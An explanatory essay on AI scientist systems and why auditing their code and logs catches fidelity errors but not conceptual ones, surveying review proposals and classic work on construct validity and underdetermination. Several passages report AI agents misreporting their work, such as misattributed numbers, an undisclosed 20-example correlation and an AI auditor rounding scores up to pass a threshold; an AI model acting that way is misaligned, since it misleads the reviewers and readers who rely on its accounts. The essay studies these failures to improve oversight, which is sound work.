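# Errors in machine-generated research that code and log inspection cannot reveal

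## What code and logs record about a study

An AI scientist system is software built on language models that carries out a study, from idea to written paper, with little or no human help. Many of these systems do research on machine learning because the experiments run entirely on a computer, so the software can propose an idea, write a program to test it, run the program and read the result. The systems usually consist of agents, which are language models that run in a loop, call tools such as a code interpreter and choose their next step.

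*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, one of the best known of these systems. It first builds an archive of research ideas and throws out those too close to published papers. Then it writes and runs experiments, drafts a conference-style paper, and passes the draft to an automated reviewer. The system described in *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the work among separate agents for ideas, planning, experiments and writing, which pass their work to each other through a shared workspace.

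A study's manuscript contains its question, argument, tables and conclusions. Its artifacts are everything else the study leaves behind, including code, data, configuration files, outputs and logs. There can be many of them. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) print the folder tree of a run by their system, XCIENTIST. It has a file for the original idea and folders for the runnable code, the datasets, the raw results, the agents' plans and inspection reports, and a trace of their conversations and tool calls. Human researchers rarely share this much. A human project usually leaves a paper that shows the path that worked, as Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-Endedness Bench*, whereas an agent's record can keep every message, command and result, including dead ends.

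### One study from question to claim

The developers of The AI Scientist submitted one of its papers, about "compositional regularization", to a workshop on negative results in deep learning. The study is small, and they published both the idea file it started from and their later check of its code and text, so readers can follow it from start to finish.

The question was whether a change in training could help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, an ability called compositional generalization. For example, a network that has practiced sums and products separately has some of this ability if it can then work out an expression that mixes the two. The system wrote the question into the idea file, along with a title, an abstract and a paragraph on related work. An auditor can look up the related work to check whether the file describes it accurately and whether someone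 has already answered the question. The auditor has little else to compare the question with, and can't judge from any program output whether it was a good one to ask.

The same file has a separate field for the hypothesis. Training adjusts a network to minimize a number called the loss. The system proposed adding a regularization term to the loss that would penalize the network when its internal representations strayed from "expected compositional structures", and it predicted that this would improve generalization. An auditor can compare the hypothesis in the idea file with the one in the manuscript. If they differ, the system may have rewritten its prediction after seeing the results.

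The idea file named two standard synthetic benchmarks, SCAN and COGS, and some real-language tasks such as translation. The finished paper instead used arithmetic expressions generated by a program, with test-set accuracy as the measure. An auditor can compare the plan, the code that produces the data and the manuscript's description of the data. Wang and colleagues do not count a difference between the plan and the manuscript as a fault if the change of design is documented and the method description and conclusion change with it. FARS makes this comparison easier than most systems do, because its planning agent has to turn the proposal into a machine-readable list of experiments before any of them run.

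The AI Scientist stores the code for each experiment as one self-contained script, with a plain-language plan of what the script should do. An auditor compares both with the method section. When the developers did so for this paper, they found the description of the penalty unclear. The code applied the penalty to the input embeddings, the vectors that stand for each incoming symbol, but a reader could think it acted on the network's hidden states, the running memory that the network carries along a sequence. One of the workshop's reviewers did summarize the method as a penalty on the hidden state.

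The AI Scientist runs code many times, in a branching tree of attempts. For each attempt it stores the script, any error message, the running time, the measurements, the figures and a verdict of "buggy" or "non-buggy". A language model then picks the most promising attempt from each stage as the starting point for the next. The manuscript therefore describes only a few branches of a much larger tree. According to *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), an auditor with the full record can detect that a system chose its results after the fact by comparing the reported findings with all the outcomes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) accordingly recommends that reviewers be able to inspect the rule for selecting results and the random seeds, which are the starting values that fix the chance elements of a run.

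The reported numbers are the easiest part of a study to check. The system's instructions require each script to save its measurements, its predictions and the correct answers in a data file. An auditor can check every number in the manuscript's tables against these files, or recompute the accuracy from the stored predictions. The auditor can also go further and re-execute the study's code to see whether it produces the same numbers.

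The files also record how the system interpreted its results, though in less detail. Between experiments and writing, a language model condenses the results into summaries. In a sample from another run of the same system, each key number comes with a short "analysis". In one entry, the language model calls the tested model's accuracy on its worst-served group of images a "significant improvement", but none of the key numbers listed there comes from the baseline, the ordinary method used for comparison. (Other files from that run do compare the two.) An auditor can find this kind of gap by reading the file. When the necessary numbers are present, the file still contains only the language model's interpretation of them, which doesn't show whether that interpretation is right.

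The last item is the claim, which appears in the manuscript's title, abstract and conclusion. The arithmetic paper claimed that the penalty did not bring the expected improvement and in some cases hindered learning. An auditor can check the direction and size of the claimed effect against the stored accuracies. The claim's breadth is harder to check, because the results cover only the networks and tasks the system tried and don't show how far the finding generalizes beyond them.

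### Execution logs and reasoning traces

People use "log" for nearly everything in such a record. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any record that comes from using an AI system, from prompts and terminal commands to timestamps and the model's own reasoning. For auditing a study, it helps to distinguish the execution log from the reasoning trace. The execution log records what the system ran, with which settings, and what came out. The reasoning trace is the text an agent produced while deciding what to do and interpreting its results.

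Shi and colleagues write each step of a run as a triple (*a*, *o*, *m*): the action the agent took, the observation that came back, and the agent's reasoning notes. The actions and observations make up the execution log, and the notes make up the reasoning trace. The execution log can show whether the system really trained the network with several random seeds. Only the reasoning trace might show why the system gave up the benchmarks it had planned to use, or whether it took a poor score as evidence against its idea or as a bug to fix.

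Shi and colleagues argue that neither the record of actions and observations nor the agent's notes are enough alone. A reader who saw only the actions and observations could not tell a principled test of a hypothesis from a random sweep through settings, while one who saw only the notes would give credit to an agent that talks about hypotheses while running broken code. Their rule is that prose may state a proposition, but only evidence from an executed action may support or refute it. This seems a sensible precaution, since the notes are the agent's own account of itself.

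A trace contains steps that researchers can label by their role in an inquiry. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) mark each step as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction, judging what a result supports, updating a belief or committing to a conclusion. They then draw links between the steps, which makes it easy to spot a result that the agent collected and never used again.

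Dubois and colleagues note that reasoning traces are available only for some models and setups. A trace can also mislead a reader who hasn't seen the agent's instructions. The AI Scientist's prompt for finding problems in an experiment includes an instruction never to criticize a lack of statistical rigor, because a later stage will handle it. An auditor who read the resulting text without the prompt might well attribute the lack of concern about statistics to the model's judgment.

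### Fidelity errors and conceptual errors

An artifact audit examines a study through its code, data and logs. Its core is the fidelity check, which tests whether the paper matches what the system did and whether the code does what its description says. A mismatch between paper, code and results is a fidelity error. For example, a table may report an accuracy that no run produced, or a method section may describe one algorithm while the program contains another. The second error can easily go unnoticed because generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *AI for Auto-Research*).

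If the log of a run is missing, an auditor cannot confirm the number attributed to it, but the missing log does not show that the number is false. Wang and colleagues make this distinction by classifying claims as supported, drifted (their word for a confirmed mismatch) or unverifiable.

A conceptual error is a flaw in the question, framing, hypothesis, design or interpretation that remains when the code and the reported numbers are correct. Suppose a study finds that larger models score higher on a test and concludes that size made the difference, although the larger models had also trained on more data. Another study might ask whether a model understands jokes and count how often the model labels them as funny. Every number in both studies could be accurate. Finding these errors requires conceptual review, which means judging whether the question is well posed, the design can answer it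 and the conclusion follows. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which sets out a framework for checking AI-produced results, makes nearly the same distinction. The framework tests whether artifacts match claims and whether tools compute correctly, but not whether a model describes the real system.

Design falls on both sides of this boundary because it is partly written in code. In the arithmetic study, the program drew training and test expressions at random from the same generator and never checked for duplicates, so about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training data. The developers found the overlap by examining the code, but they also had to know that a test of generalization needs unseen examples. The program ran without error, and rerunning it would reproduce the overlap along with the scores. Reviewers of FARS papers also need more than the record itself. They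 use the code, logs and raw outputs to check for eight kinds of failure. Some are plain fidelity errors (fabricated results, methods that exist only in the text), while others, such as a flawed experimental design, require judgment about what the experiment was for.

A conceptual error in any of the four remaining places can leave little or no trace in the code, and the arithmetic study has a weakness in each.

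- The question. The idea file asks for representations that follow "expected compositional structures" and never says what those structures are. Without that, it is hard to say what would count as success apart from a higher score.
- The framing, by which a study presents its narrow experiment as a case of something larger. The paper's title speaks of neural network generalization. The reviewers pointed out that the experiments covered only LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences, and that the result might not carry over to transformers, the kind behind today's language models. One can also ask whether accuracy on short arithmetic expressions captures compositional generalization in the first place, which is a matter of construct validity.
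- The hypothesis. Why should a penalty on large changes from one step of a sequence to the next make a network compositional? The reviewers wanted a clearer justification, and no line of code could have supplied one.
- The interpretation. One model in the study, which used an attention mechanism, reached high accuracy, and it would be natural to read this as a sign that it had learned to combine parts. The developers traced most of it to the easiness of the task, since performance fell sharply once they made the expressions more complex. They needed further tests to find that out.

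Wang and colleagues examine three links: from evidence to idea, from idea to implementation, and from experiment to claim. The third covers cases where a paper credits one component with a gain measured only for the whole system. Auditors can catch this error from a list of the comparisons that the research system ran, but the list won't reveal a needed comparison that nobody thought of.

Researchers disagree about whether auditing a study's code and logs can replace reading the paper or only complement it. In *Review the Code, Not the Story*, Chen (2026) proposes code-first peer review, in which reviewers work from executed code and a report generated from it instead of the authors' manuscript. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* recommends that journals and conferences require logs and code alongside the manuscript.

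## Proposals to review code and logs before the manuscript

Reviewers usually start from the manuscript. Chen objects to this because the authors decide what goes into it. They can leave out failed runs, the poor tuning of a baseline or how they picked their random seeds, and reviewers rarely have time to find these in the code. The quality of the writing can then make the evidence seem stronger or weaker than it is.

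*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that because of language models, a manuscript's length and polish no longer separate good work from bad. Reviewers used to treat a polished manuscript as proof of work, since someone who had written so much, so carefully, had probably done the research too. One author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) proposes that automatic records of an AI agent's work take the place of reputation and sanctions. Reviewers can question human authors, who lose standing if their answers prove unreliable, but an agent has no reputation to lose, and its explanations may not match what it did.

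The argument also has a mathematical version. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model a venue (a journal or conference) that may receive more claims than it can check. Let *R* be the rate at which claims arrive, *C* the cost of producing decisive evidence about one claim, and *B* the amount of such evidence the community can process in a given time. The "verification pressure" is

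Λ = *RC* / *B*.

As long as Λ is at most 1, reviewers can check everything. Above 1, they check only a fraction *q* = 1/Λ of the papers and judge the rest by cheap signals, such as small benchmark gains or the appearance of technical depth. The correlation ρ between a paper's score and its true scientific value is then

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − *q*)² *r*),

where *r* is the variance of the errors in the cheap signals divided by the variance of true value among the papers. If the pressure is 4, so that reviewers check a quarter of the papers, and *r* is 1, the correlation is 0.8. If *r* is 4, it falls to about 0.55. In a second part of the model, authors divide their effort between doing sound work and looking good. When checks are rare enough and looking good pays well enough, the best strategy is to put no effort into sound work at all. You and colleagues conclude that AI should run code, repeat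 experiments with new seeds and stress-test results, instead of imitating human reviews.

The model assumes that a checked paper gets a score equal to its true value, which for empirical work includes validity and generality. Rerunning code reveals only part of that value. The model allows for this through *C*, the raw cost of a check divided by how decisive the check is. A simulation may be easy to rerun, but if it fails to capture the real mechanism, rerunning it proves little and *C* is high. The formulas therefore favor more decisive checks.

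There is also some direct evidence that reviewers miss problems in the code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI evaluator that reads a study's report, inspects its code and reruns it. The researchers applied it to 30 studies of the inner workings of neural networks, 20 of them by AI agents. Three of the researchers also filled in the same checklists by hand, taking an average of 2.2 hours per study. The evaluator caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 more that they had missed. In one study, an agent had computed a correlation on only the first 20 examples without mentioning it. The correlation was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full dataset. The human who assessed that study had not reported the problem.

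### Chen's code-first review

Chen's June 2026 proposal covers research whose evidence comes from running programs. Authors send reviewers a package of files instead of a manuscript. It contains their code, their data or a script that fetches it, a description of the computing environment, the experiment scripts, the baselines and a claim manifest. The manifest is a short structured file that states the problem in one line, then lists each claim with the script that should produce the evidence, the metric, the baselines and the expected direction of the result. It also lists known limitations.

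Chen divides the process into eight stages, which come down to six steps:

1. The venue's AI system checks that the package is complete and rebuilds the computing environment. It records every repair it makes, because code that runs only after heavy repair should not earn the same status as code that runs at once.
2. It audits the code for hardcoded results, leaks of test data into training and baselines that run under unfair conditions.
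3. It runs the experiments within a fixed budget and extracts the numbers.
4. It fills in a claim-evidence matrix, which has one row per claim and gives the evidence, the caveats and a status.
5. It writes a text that resembles a manuscript, the "Generated Review View". Every substantial empirical statement links to code, a log or an output file, and the text may not infer novelty, significance or generality beyond what the authors submitted.
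6. Human reviewers read this text with the supporting reports, hear the authors' reply and decide. The authors cannot edit the text. To change it they must change the code or the manifest, and the system then runs again.

Chen illustrates the process with an invented submission about a scheduler, a program that decides which data a network sends next. The submission makes three claims, and the system fills in the matrix roughly as follows.

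| Claim | Evidence found | Caveat | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scheduler cuts the longest delays when traffic comes in bursts | The script ran with five random seeds against two baselines | Synthetic traffic only | Scoped |
| It keeps up throughput when the network loses data | The script ran with three seeds, at loss rates from 0 to 40% | One baseline failed at 40% loss; fewer than five seeds | Partial |
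| It generalizes to real 5G deployments | No script, traffic recording or hardware profile | The claim goes beyond the evidence | Unsupported |

The third claim is an overreaching conclusion, which is a conceptual error, but the system catches it with little more than a lookup. The manifest entry has no script, metric or baselines, and the package contains nothing from a real network. Marking the claim unsupported requires no knowledge of scheduling or judgment about 5G. In an ordinary manuscript, the same sentence could have appeared in the conclusion, where the good results on delay would have made it look plausible. The strongest point in favor of the proposal is probably that some conceptual errors are easy to find once authors have to list their claims and attach evidence to each.

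This example depends on the authors having left the fields empty. If they had named the delay script as their evidence for the 5G claim, the row would show a script, a metric and five successful runs, and someone would have to decide whether synthetic bursts are enough like 5G traffic. A language model might well raise that doubt, but it would then be doing conceptual review. The first claim has a similar gap, because "scoped" means that the result holds for the traffic supplied, not that this traffic is worth studying or that the chosen measure of delay is the one that matters to users.

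### What Chen leaves to human reviewers

Chen concedes that raw code "cannot fully specify the intended contribution or research question", so authors have to write a manifest. Even this form of review therefore begins with the authors' description of their own work.

Chen also says that code cannot decide whether a problem is important, whether a simplified model is acceptable or whether a negative result is valuable. A study of an unimportant question can still reach a correct answer, but a study's conclusion may not follow if its simplified model is unacceptable. The scheduler's synthetic traffic and the arithmetic expressions that The AI Scientist used to study compositional generalization are both simplifications. Chen leaves such questions, and therefore a large part of conceptual review, to human reviewers.

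One of Chen's reasons for keeping humans in charge is likely to weaken. Chen cites two benchmarks, from 2024 and 2025. The best agents scored 21% at replicating papers on one, and 21% on the hardest tasks in rerunning published code on the other. These scores are a poor guide to current agents. Chen's concession about the research question does not depend on how capable the agents are, because even an agent that ran every script perfectly would need the authors to tell it what they meant to find out.

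The proposal may also make conceptual review harder in one respect. Chen's sample manifest has no field for why the authors expect their method to work or why they think their metric measures what they care about. The workshop reviewers of the arithmetic paper asked for this kind of justification. Under code-first review, they would have had less of the authors' reasoning to criticize, although its absence might have been easier to notice. Chen has not built the system, but suggests an experiment in which some reviewers get ordinary manuscripts and others get generated packages. The outcomes would include review time, confidence and the number of unsupported claims found, but none would directly count badly posed questions or poorly chosen measures.

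### Claims recorded during the research

Chen's system maps claims to evidence after the authors have finished. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that agents record their claims as they work. An ordinary trace lists an agent's calls to models and tools in order, so a scientist who doubts a sentence in the paper has to search through hundreds of calls to find the measurement it is based on.

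In the proposed format, each claim is a record with its own identifier and links to its evidence. The record can also name the table entry that the agent read and the value it found there. A checker, which may be a script, a language model or a person, then attaches a verdict such as "supported", "contradicted" or "needs human review". Later verdicts don't overwrite earlier ones. In one example, a draft reports a score of 87.4 while the results file has 84.7. A reviewer can find this claim directly by listing the claims that failed their checks.

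That example is a fidelity error. A second example, from an automated materials laboratory, suggests that the format could also help with conceptual errors. When the laboratory's software reports a new material, the record links the claim to the sample, the instrument file, the reference database and the rule for deciding what counts as new. If chemists later dispute the discovery, they can check whether the measurement, the database comparison or the rule was wrong. Yin and colleagues chose this case because a real autonomous laboratory's claims had led to a dispute and a published correction.

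The record only makes the rule visible. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a trace "can faithfully record a bad novelty criterion or a biased benchmark". Visibility has some value, because nobody can criticize a rule they don't know about, but someone still has to judge whether the rule is sound. *AutoResearch* (2026), which describes a system that keeps a ledger of the evidence behind its papers, similarly warns that intact provenance, an unbroken record of where each result came from, does not certify scientific validity.

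### Replace, reorder or add

Three of the proposals would replace the manuscript, at least during review. Chen's is the mildest of these, since authors could still publish an ordinary article after acceptance. Under Chen's proposal, venues could also start by requiring only a manifest and a checklist, and move to generated packages later.

Kostakos proposes that authors submit a 1,500-word brief with an appendix of any length. Human reviewers would read the brief and judge whether the research is worthwhile, whether the approach is convincing and whether the gains justify the effort. AI models would recompute the statistics in the appendix, rerun the code and give the reviewers a checklist. Kostakos answers the objection that reviewers would skip the details of the method by arguing that rerunning an analysis is a far stronger check than a tired reviewer skimming a methods section. That is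 plausible for fidelity errors but much less plausible for errors of design. A rerun would have missed the overlap in the arithmetic study's data, and the details that exposed it would have been in an appendix that no human had to read. Kostakos calls the paper a provocation and leaves open who would check the AI verifiers.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, proposing that research be published as a folder with four layers: the scientific logic, the code, a map of everything the researchers tried (including dead ends) and the raw evidence. An agent would write a paper from the folder whenever a reader wanted one. The folder would still contain the question and the claims as structured files, so the proposal replaces only the narrative.

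Liu and colleagues also automate part of what reviewers do with those ideas. In their first stage of review, "conceptual verification", an AI auditor reads the folder without running anything and applies rules about what evidence each kind of claim needs. For example, a claim about a cause needs an experiment that isolates the cause, and a general claim needs varied test conditions. When the researchers broadened one narrow claim in each of 23 folders to universal scope, the auditor flagged all 23. This is a good result, but the narrow evidence was in the same folder as the inflated claim, so the task was more like spotting Chen's 5G claim than spotting a badly chosen measure. The auditor also scored leniently, rounding its overall score up just far enough to reach the acceptance threshold in 17 of the 23 folders. The researchers leave significance, novelty and problem formulation to human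 reviewers.

Other proposals would keep the manuscript but have the artifacts checked first. You et al. propose a quick test of whether a paper's main claims correspond to actual code, data or proofs, with a full review only for papers that pass. They also suggest that authors name one primary claim and attach a plan for verifying it. *SE Journals in 2036* (2026) imagines software engineering journals that check structure and basic definitions automatically, then have human experts assess the motivation, sampling, methods and analysis of the remaining papers. *FactReview* (2026) presents an AI reviewer that runs a paper's code and checks outside references before it writes anything.

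The largest group of proposals would add artifacts to the review of the manuscript. It includes the recommendation in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* to submit logs and code with the paper, and the claim records of Yin and colleagues. *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI* (Treude, Poskitt and Hoda, 2026) makes the fullest case. At ICSE, a major software engineering conference, authors can volunteer their artifacts for evaluation only after their paper is accepted, so the result has no effect on acceptance. Treude and colleagues want reviewers to treat code and data as primary evidence alongside the text whenever a paper's claims depend on them. Reviewers would still judge a theoretical paper by its argument.

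Unlike Kostakos, Treude and colleagues think that judging whether an analysis is sound still takes human expertise. They want reviewers to make room for this by spending less time criticizing the narrative. However, they include the clarity of a paper's motivation among the narrative features that are quick to assess, and a badly posed question may show up there first, so reviewers could miss it. Treude and colleagues also warn that AI can make artifacts look thorough and well documented as easily as it polishes prose, so reviewers could end up rewarding tidy repositories.

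Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, ask for less because many authors won't share their code. Across five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences, the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025. They propose that authors submit training logs, the model's predictions and the script that scores them. In a small trial with five experienced reviewers, checking a short script took about 5 minutes and a longer one 45 minutes to an hour. Hicsonmez and colleagues warn that passing this check would not validate the training pipeline or even show that the predictions were genuine. They see the paper as conveying the ideas and the code as supporting it. Missing code should be less of a problem for AI scientist systems, which can save everything they run.

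Bai and colleagues also want both, with AI running the code and humans judging novelty, contribution and framing. They base this partly on the 20 failures that only their human evaluators found, which they say involved interpretation and scope. The one example they describe is less clear-cut. An agent reported a neuron's score of +0.13 as if it held for the whole task, but the figure came from a single translation task. A careful artifact audit could have caught this mismatch between the report and the results.

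None of these papers argues that checks on code and logs could fully replace conceptual review. The closest they come is letting an AI do some of the judging, as Liu and colleagues do. *TRACE* (2026), a set of principles for research teams that work with AI agents, allows this for the interpretation of results. Where no test can settle a question, it says that a person or a different AI agent should judge it against the evidence and the reasoning. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) raises the possibility that a machine could handle verification while a single human expert judges significance, and asks whether the second and third reviewers would still be necessary.

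## Why a faithful record can leave the conclusion open

An auditor who judges a study only by its code, logs and outputs must reach the same verdict on any two studies whose files are identical. If a study could leave the same files whether a claim is true or false, any firm verdict on that claim will be wrong in one of the two cases. A more careful or intelligent auditor would do no better, because the files don't contain the information needed to tell the cases apart.

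### One record, two situations

Suppose a program labels chemical compounds as toxic or safe by looking up each one in a database and repeating the entry. To test it, researchers pick 1,000 compounds and count an answer as correct when it matches the same database. The program scores 1,000 out of 1,000, and the manuscript claims that it identifies toxic compounds with perfect accuracy.

The program scores 1,000 out of 1,000 whether all the database entries are right, in which case the claim is true of these compounds, or 200 are wrong, in which case its true accuracy is 80%. The files can't be used to tell these cases apart because they contain only what the database lists, not which compounds are really toxic. A fidelity check would pass, since the manuscript and the log give the same number. Rerunning the code would produce a perfect score again, and so would testing a fresh sample of compounds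 from the database.

A good auditor would still object that the score is worthless as evidence of accuracy, because the scripts show that the program and the scoring code read the same file. That objection is correct in both situations, but it leaves the true accuracy unknown. Finding the true accuracy requires evidence from outside the study, though perhaps not much. If a fifth of the entries are wrong, laboratory tests of 20 randomly chosen compounds would find at least one wrong entry about 99% of the time.

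*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an AI-run study in which the same database supplied both the truth and the audit labels. Hicsonmez and colleagues warn that checking training logs may not expose "lookup cheating", in which a model recovers the answers from the test items' identifiers.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proves a version of the argument for an AI agent that must decide whether to act on a user's request or ask a question first. If the record of everything the agent may read has the same distribution in two situations, then under any policy the agent is equally likely in both to act before asking its first question. If the two distributions are only similar, the probabilities of acting first can differ by at most the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of possible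 records.

Applied to auditing, the result puts a floor under an auditor's errors. Let *a* be the probability that the auditor accepts a claim when it is true, *b* the probability of accepting it when it is false, and *d* the distance between the records. Then *a* − *b* is at most *d*, so

(1 − *a*) + *b* ≥ 1 − *d*.

The left side adds the rate of rejecting true claims to the rate of accepting false ones. In the toxicity study *d* is 0, so the two rates add up to 1, as they would if the auditor tossed a coin. If *d* is 0.1, an auditor who accepts 95% of true claims must accept at least 85% of false ones.

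An auditor can answer "unverifiable", which is correct for the toxicity study, but must first think of the second situation. The shared database is a strong hint in this study, but other studies may offer none.

The argument doesn't apply when a claim concerns only the computation, such as that a script prints a certain number. Formal mathematics is the clearest case. Ding and colleagues point to theorem proving, where a program called a proof assistant checks every step, so a complete file is enough to determine whether the stated theorem follows. Most claims in empirical research extend beyond the computation to untested data or to an ability such as generalization.

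### Three classes of error

An auditor can find some errors from the record alone. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most of their unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. An auditor can correct such a number without judging the science, by tracing it to the run it is supposed to describe. Checking that the number appears somewhere in the files isn't enough, because almost all of the misattributed numbers do. An auditor can also find mismatches between text and code this way. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) reran released code and found that one paper states a temperature setting its code does not use.

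Which errors a record can reveal also depends on how it is checked. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a program that traces reported numbers to their sources. It flagged all 49 reports that differed from their results file or log, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log all gave the same wrong result. An AI model that read the same material flagged 23 of the 25. Dong established the true results by re-execution, so an artifact audit that included a rerun could also have exposed these errors.

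Other errors are visible in the record only to a reader who brings an outside standard. Suppose an AI scientist system tests six changes to a training method, finds no statistically significant improvement from any of them, and concludes that none works. The log contains all six tests and the manuscript reports them accurately. Whether the conclusion follows depends on the tests' power, which is the probability that a test detects an effect that is really there. If each test has 30% power, it misses a real effect 70% of the time. Six independent tests would then miss six real effects with probability

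0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12.

So even if all six changes worked, about one study in eight would find nothing. Finding nothing is even weaker evidence that none of them works. With the usual 5% rate of false positives, all six tests find no effect about 74% of the time if no change works and 54% of the time if exactly one does. If the tests share data, they may also miss real effects together, and the chance of missing all six could then be as high as 70%.

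The log does not contain the 30% figure. An auditor can calculate the power from the number of runs and the spread of their results, but only after deciding how large an improvement would matter. For an improvement of 1.44 standard errors, the power is about 30%. If only improvements twice that size matter, the same runs have a power of about 82%, and the chance of missing six real effects falls to roughly 1 in 30,000. The conclusion would then be well founded, at least for effects of that size. The files are the same in both cases, so the auditor needs knowledge of the field to decide what size of improvement matters.

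The remaining errors concern questions that the record cannot settle, such as the accuracy of the toxicity program. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) acknowledges a real case. The system it describes does research on how four-legged robots navigate, and saves every consultation, revision and tool by design. Its evaluation included an ablation, a comparison meant to show what part of a system contributes. However, a different researcher ran each arm, and the audit trail does not capture the differences between the two researchers. Any gap between the arms could therefore be due to the system or to the person operating it, and even the whole trail would not show which.

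The choice of experiments also depends on something outside the files. One component of that system, kkanbu, advises the other agents using a profile built from interviews with a researcher. The trail contains kkanbu's answers but not the interviews, and a different researcher's profile would have led to different experiments.

### Measures, questions and assumptions

Researchers faced these problems long before AI agents began writing papers. In psychology, the difficulty was often whether a test measured what it was supposed to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a "construct" as an attribute, such as anxiety, that people are assumed to have and that a test is supposed to reflect. The obvious way to validate a test is to compare it with an accepted criterion, but they warn that sometimes "the criterion is no more valid than the test".

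Their example is a test in which some patients count the dots in a drawing, which might be a sign of "compulsive rigidity". A researcher could compare this habit with psychiatrists' ratings of rigidity. But a psychiatrist might rate an easygoing patient as rigid because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, and counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as that. If the test and the ratings agree, they probably have something in common, but the agreement doesn't establish that either one measures rigidity. The toxicity study is an extreme case because the agreement there was guaranteed.

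Cronbach and Meehl's remedy is to test many different predictions from a theory of the construct. Scores on an anxiety test should correlate with sweating under stress and with friends' ratings of tenseness, for example, but perhaps not with social class. Most of this evidence comes from other studies, so one study's files can contain only a small part of it. Readers also have to agree on the theory. If one researcher takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may persuade the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. Two auditors could disagree about a log in the same way, even if both read it correctly.

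A study can also answer the wrong question even when it measures the right thing. Statisticians call a false positive an error of the first kind and a missed effect an error of the second kind. *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957) adds a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". In one of its cases, an engineer brought a statistician a list of 19 particle diameters, explained that he couldn't observe particles smaller than 0.7, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance. The statistician gave him an article on samples with a missing tail.

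The engineer had let particles settle in a liquid and measured the percentage still suspended as time passed. The elapsed time fixed each diameter, so the diameters were not a sample. He went back to the statistician only because one of his calculations gave a value far outside the range of a printed table. An auditor who compared his arithmetic with the article would have found nothing wrong.

Another of Kimball's cases shows that an error's class can depend on how much the researchers wrote down. A geneticist wanted to compare the mutations caused by neutrons with those caused by gamma rays. About 7% of the radiation in the neutron experiment was really gamma rays, so he reduced the neutron doses by 7%. He left the mutation counts alone, although they still included the mutations from the gamma rays. If *b*ₙ and *b*ᵧ are the true effects per unit dose of neutrons and gamma rays, the fitted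 effect of the neutrons was not *b*ₙ but

*b*ₙ + (0.07 / 0.93) *b*ᵧ.

In Kimball's case, the statistician's regression was otherwise correct, but the doses he received were already "corrected", and he never asked how. An auditor with only his files would have seen that word and the numbers, and could not have told from them whether the correction was right. If a script in the files had multiplied the doses by 0.93, an auditor who knew some radiation biology could have spotted the mistake.

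The French physicist Duhem described the most general form of the problem in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. He argued that a prediction never follows from one hypothesis alone, because it also depends on assumptions about the instruments and on much accepted theory. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of these is wrong, but not which.

Duhem's example is an experiment by Otto Wiener on the direction in which polarized light vibrates. If F. E. Neumann's theory were correct, a certain arrangement of beams should have produced light and dark bands. No bands appeared, so Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. Henri Poincaré then showed that Neumann's theory was consistent with this result if physicists measured the intensity of light by a different form of energy. The same photographic plate therefore either contradicts Neumann's theory or is consistent with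 it, depending on the assumed link between energy and brightness.

Cronbach and Meehl point out that when a psychologist's prediction fails, the theory may be wrong, the test may not measure the construct, or the experiment may have been a poor test of the theory. The log of a disappointing score in The AI Scientist's arithmetic study is compatible with all three explanations. The penalty it tried may not make networks compositional, accuracy on arithmetic expressions may not measure compositionality, or the overlap between training and test data may have hidden a benefit.

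Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, took the idea much further. He held that statements about the world are tested against experience "only as a corporate body", and that people can keep any statement, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs. On that view, every error would be undetermined, since one could always doubt that the log was genuine. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that such theses are either true but harmless or dramatic and false, according to an editors' note printed with Duhem's chapter. The identical-records argument depends only on a weaker claim, that one set of files does not distinguish two particular situations. Other evidence may distinguish them easily, as the 20 laboratory tests would.

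The biostatisticians Leek and Peng (2015) point out in *Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong* that an analysis anyone can recompute from shared code and data may still suffer from poor design, missing data or confounding, in which an omitted variable produces the apparent effect. Peng and Hicks (2020), in *Reproducible Research*, call reproducibility an internal check and note that running code and seeing the expected result provides very little new information.

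Peng and Hicks also describe a case that supports audits. A 2006 study claimed to predict from gene activity which patients would respond to chemotherapy. Other researchers could reproduce its results only by deliberately putting errors into the analysis. Without that reconstruction, Peng and Hicks write, people might never have learned what the mistakes were. But the researchers found the mistakes by working out what the analysis did and recognizing that it was wrong. Rerunning the faulty analysis would only have confirmed the published numbers.

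### What auditors can add to the record

One objection is that real auditors don't rely only on the files. They also know that databases contain mistakes and that small experiments miss real effects. If *K* is everything an auditor knows beforehand, the verdict depends on both the record and *K*, so the argument applies only to situations where both are the same.

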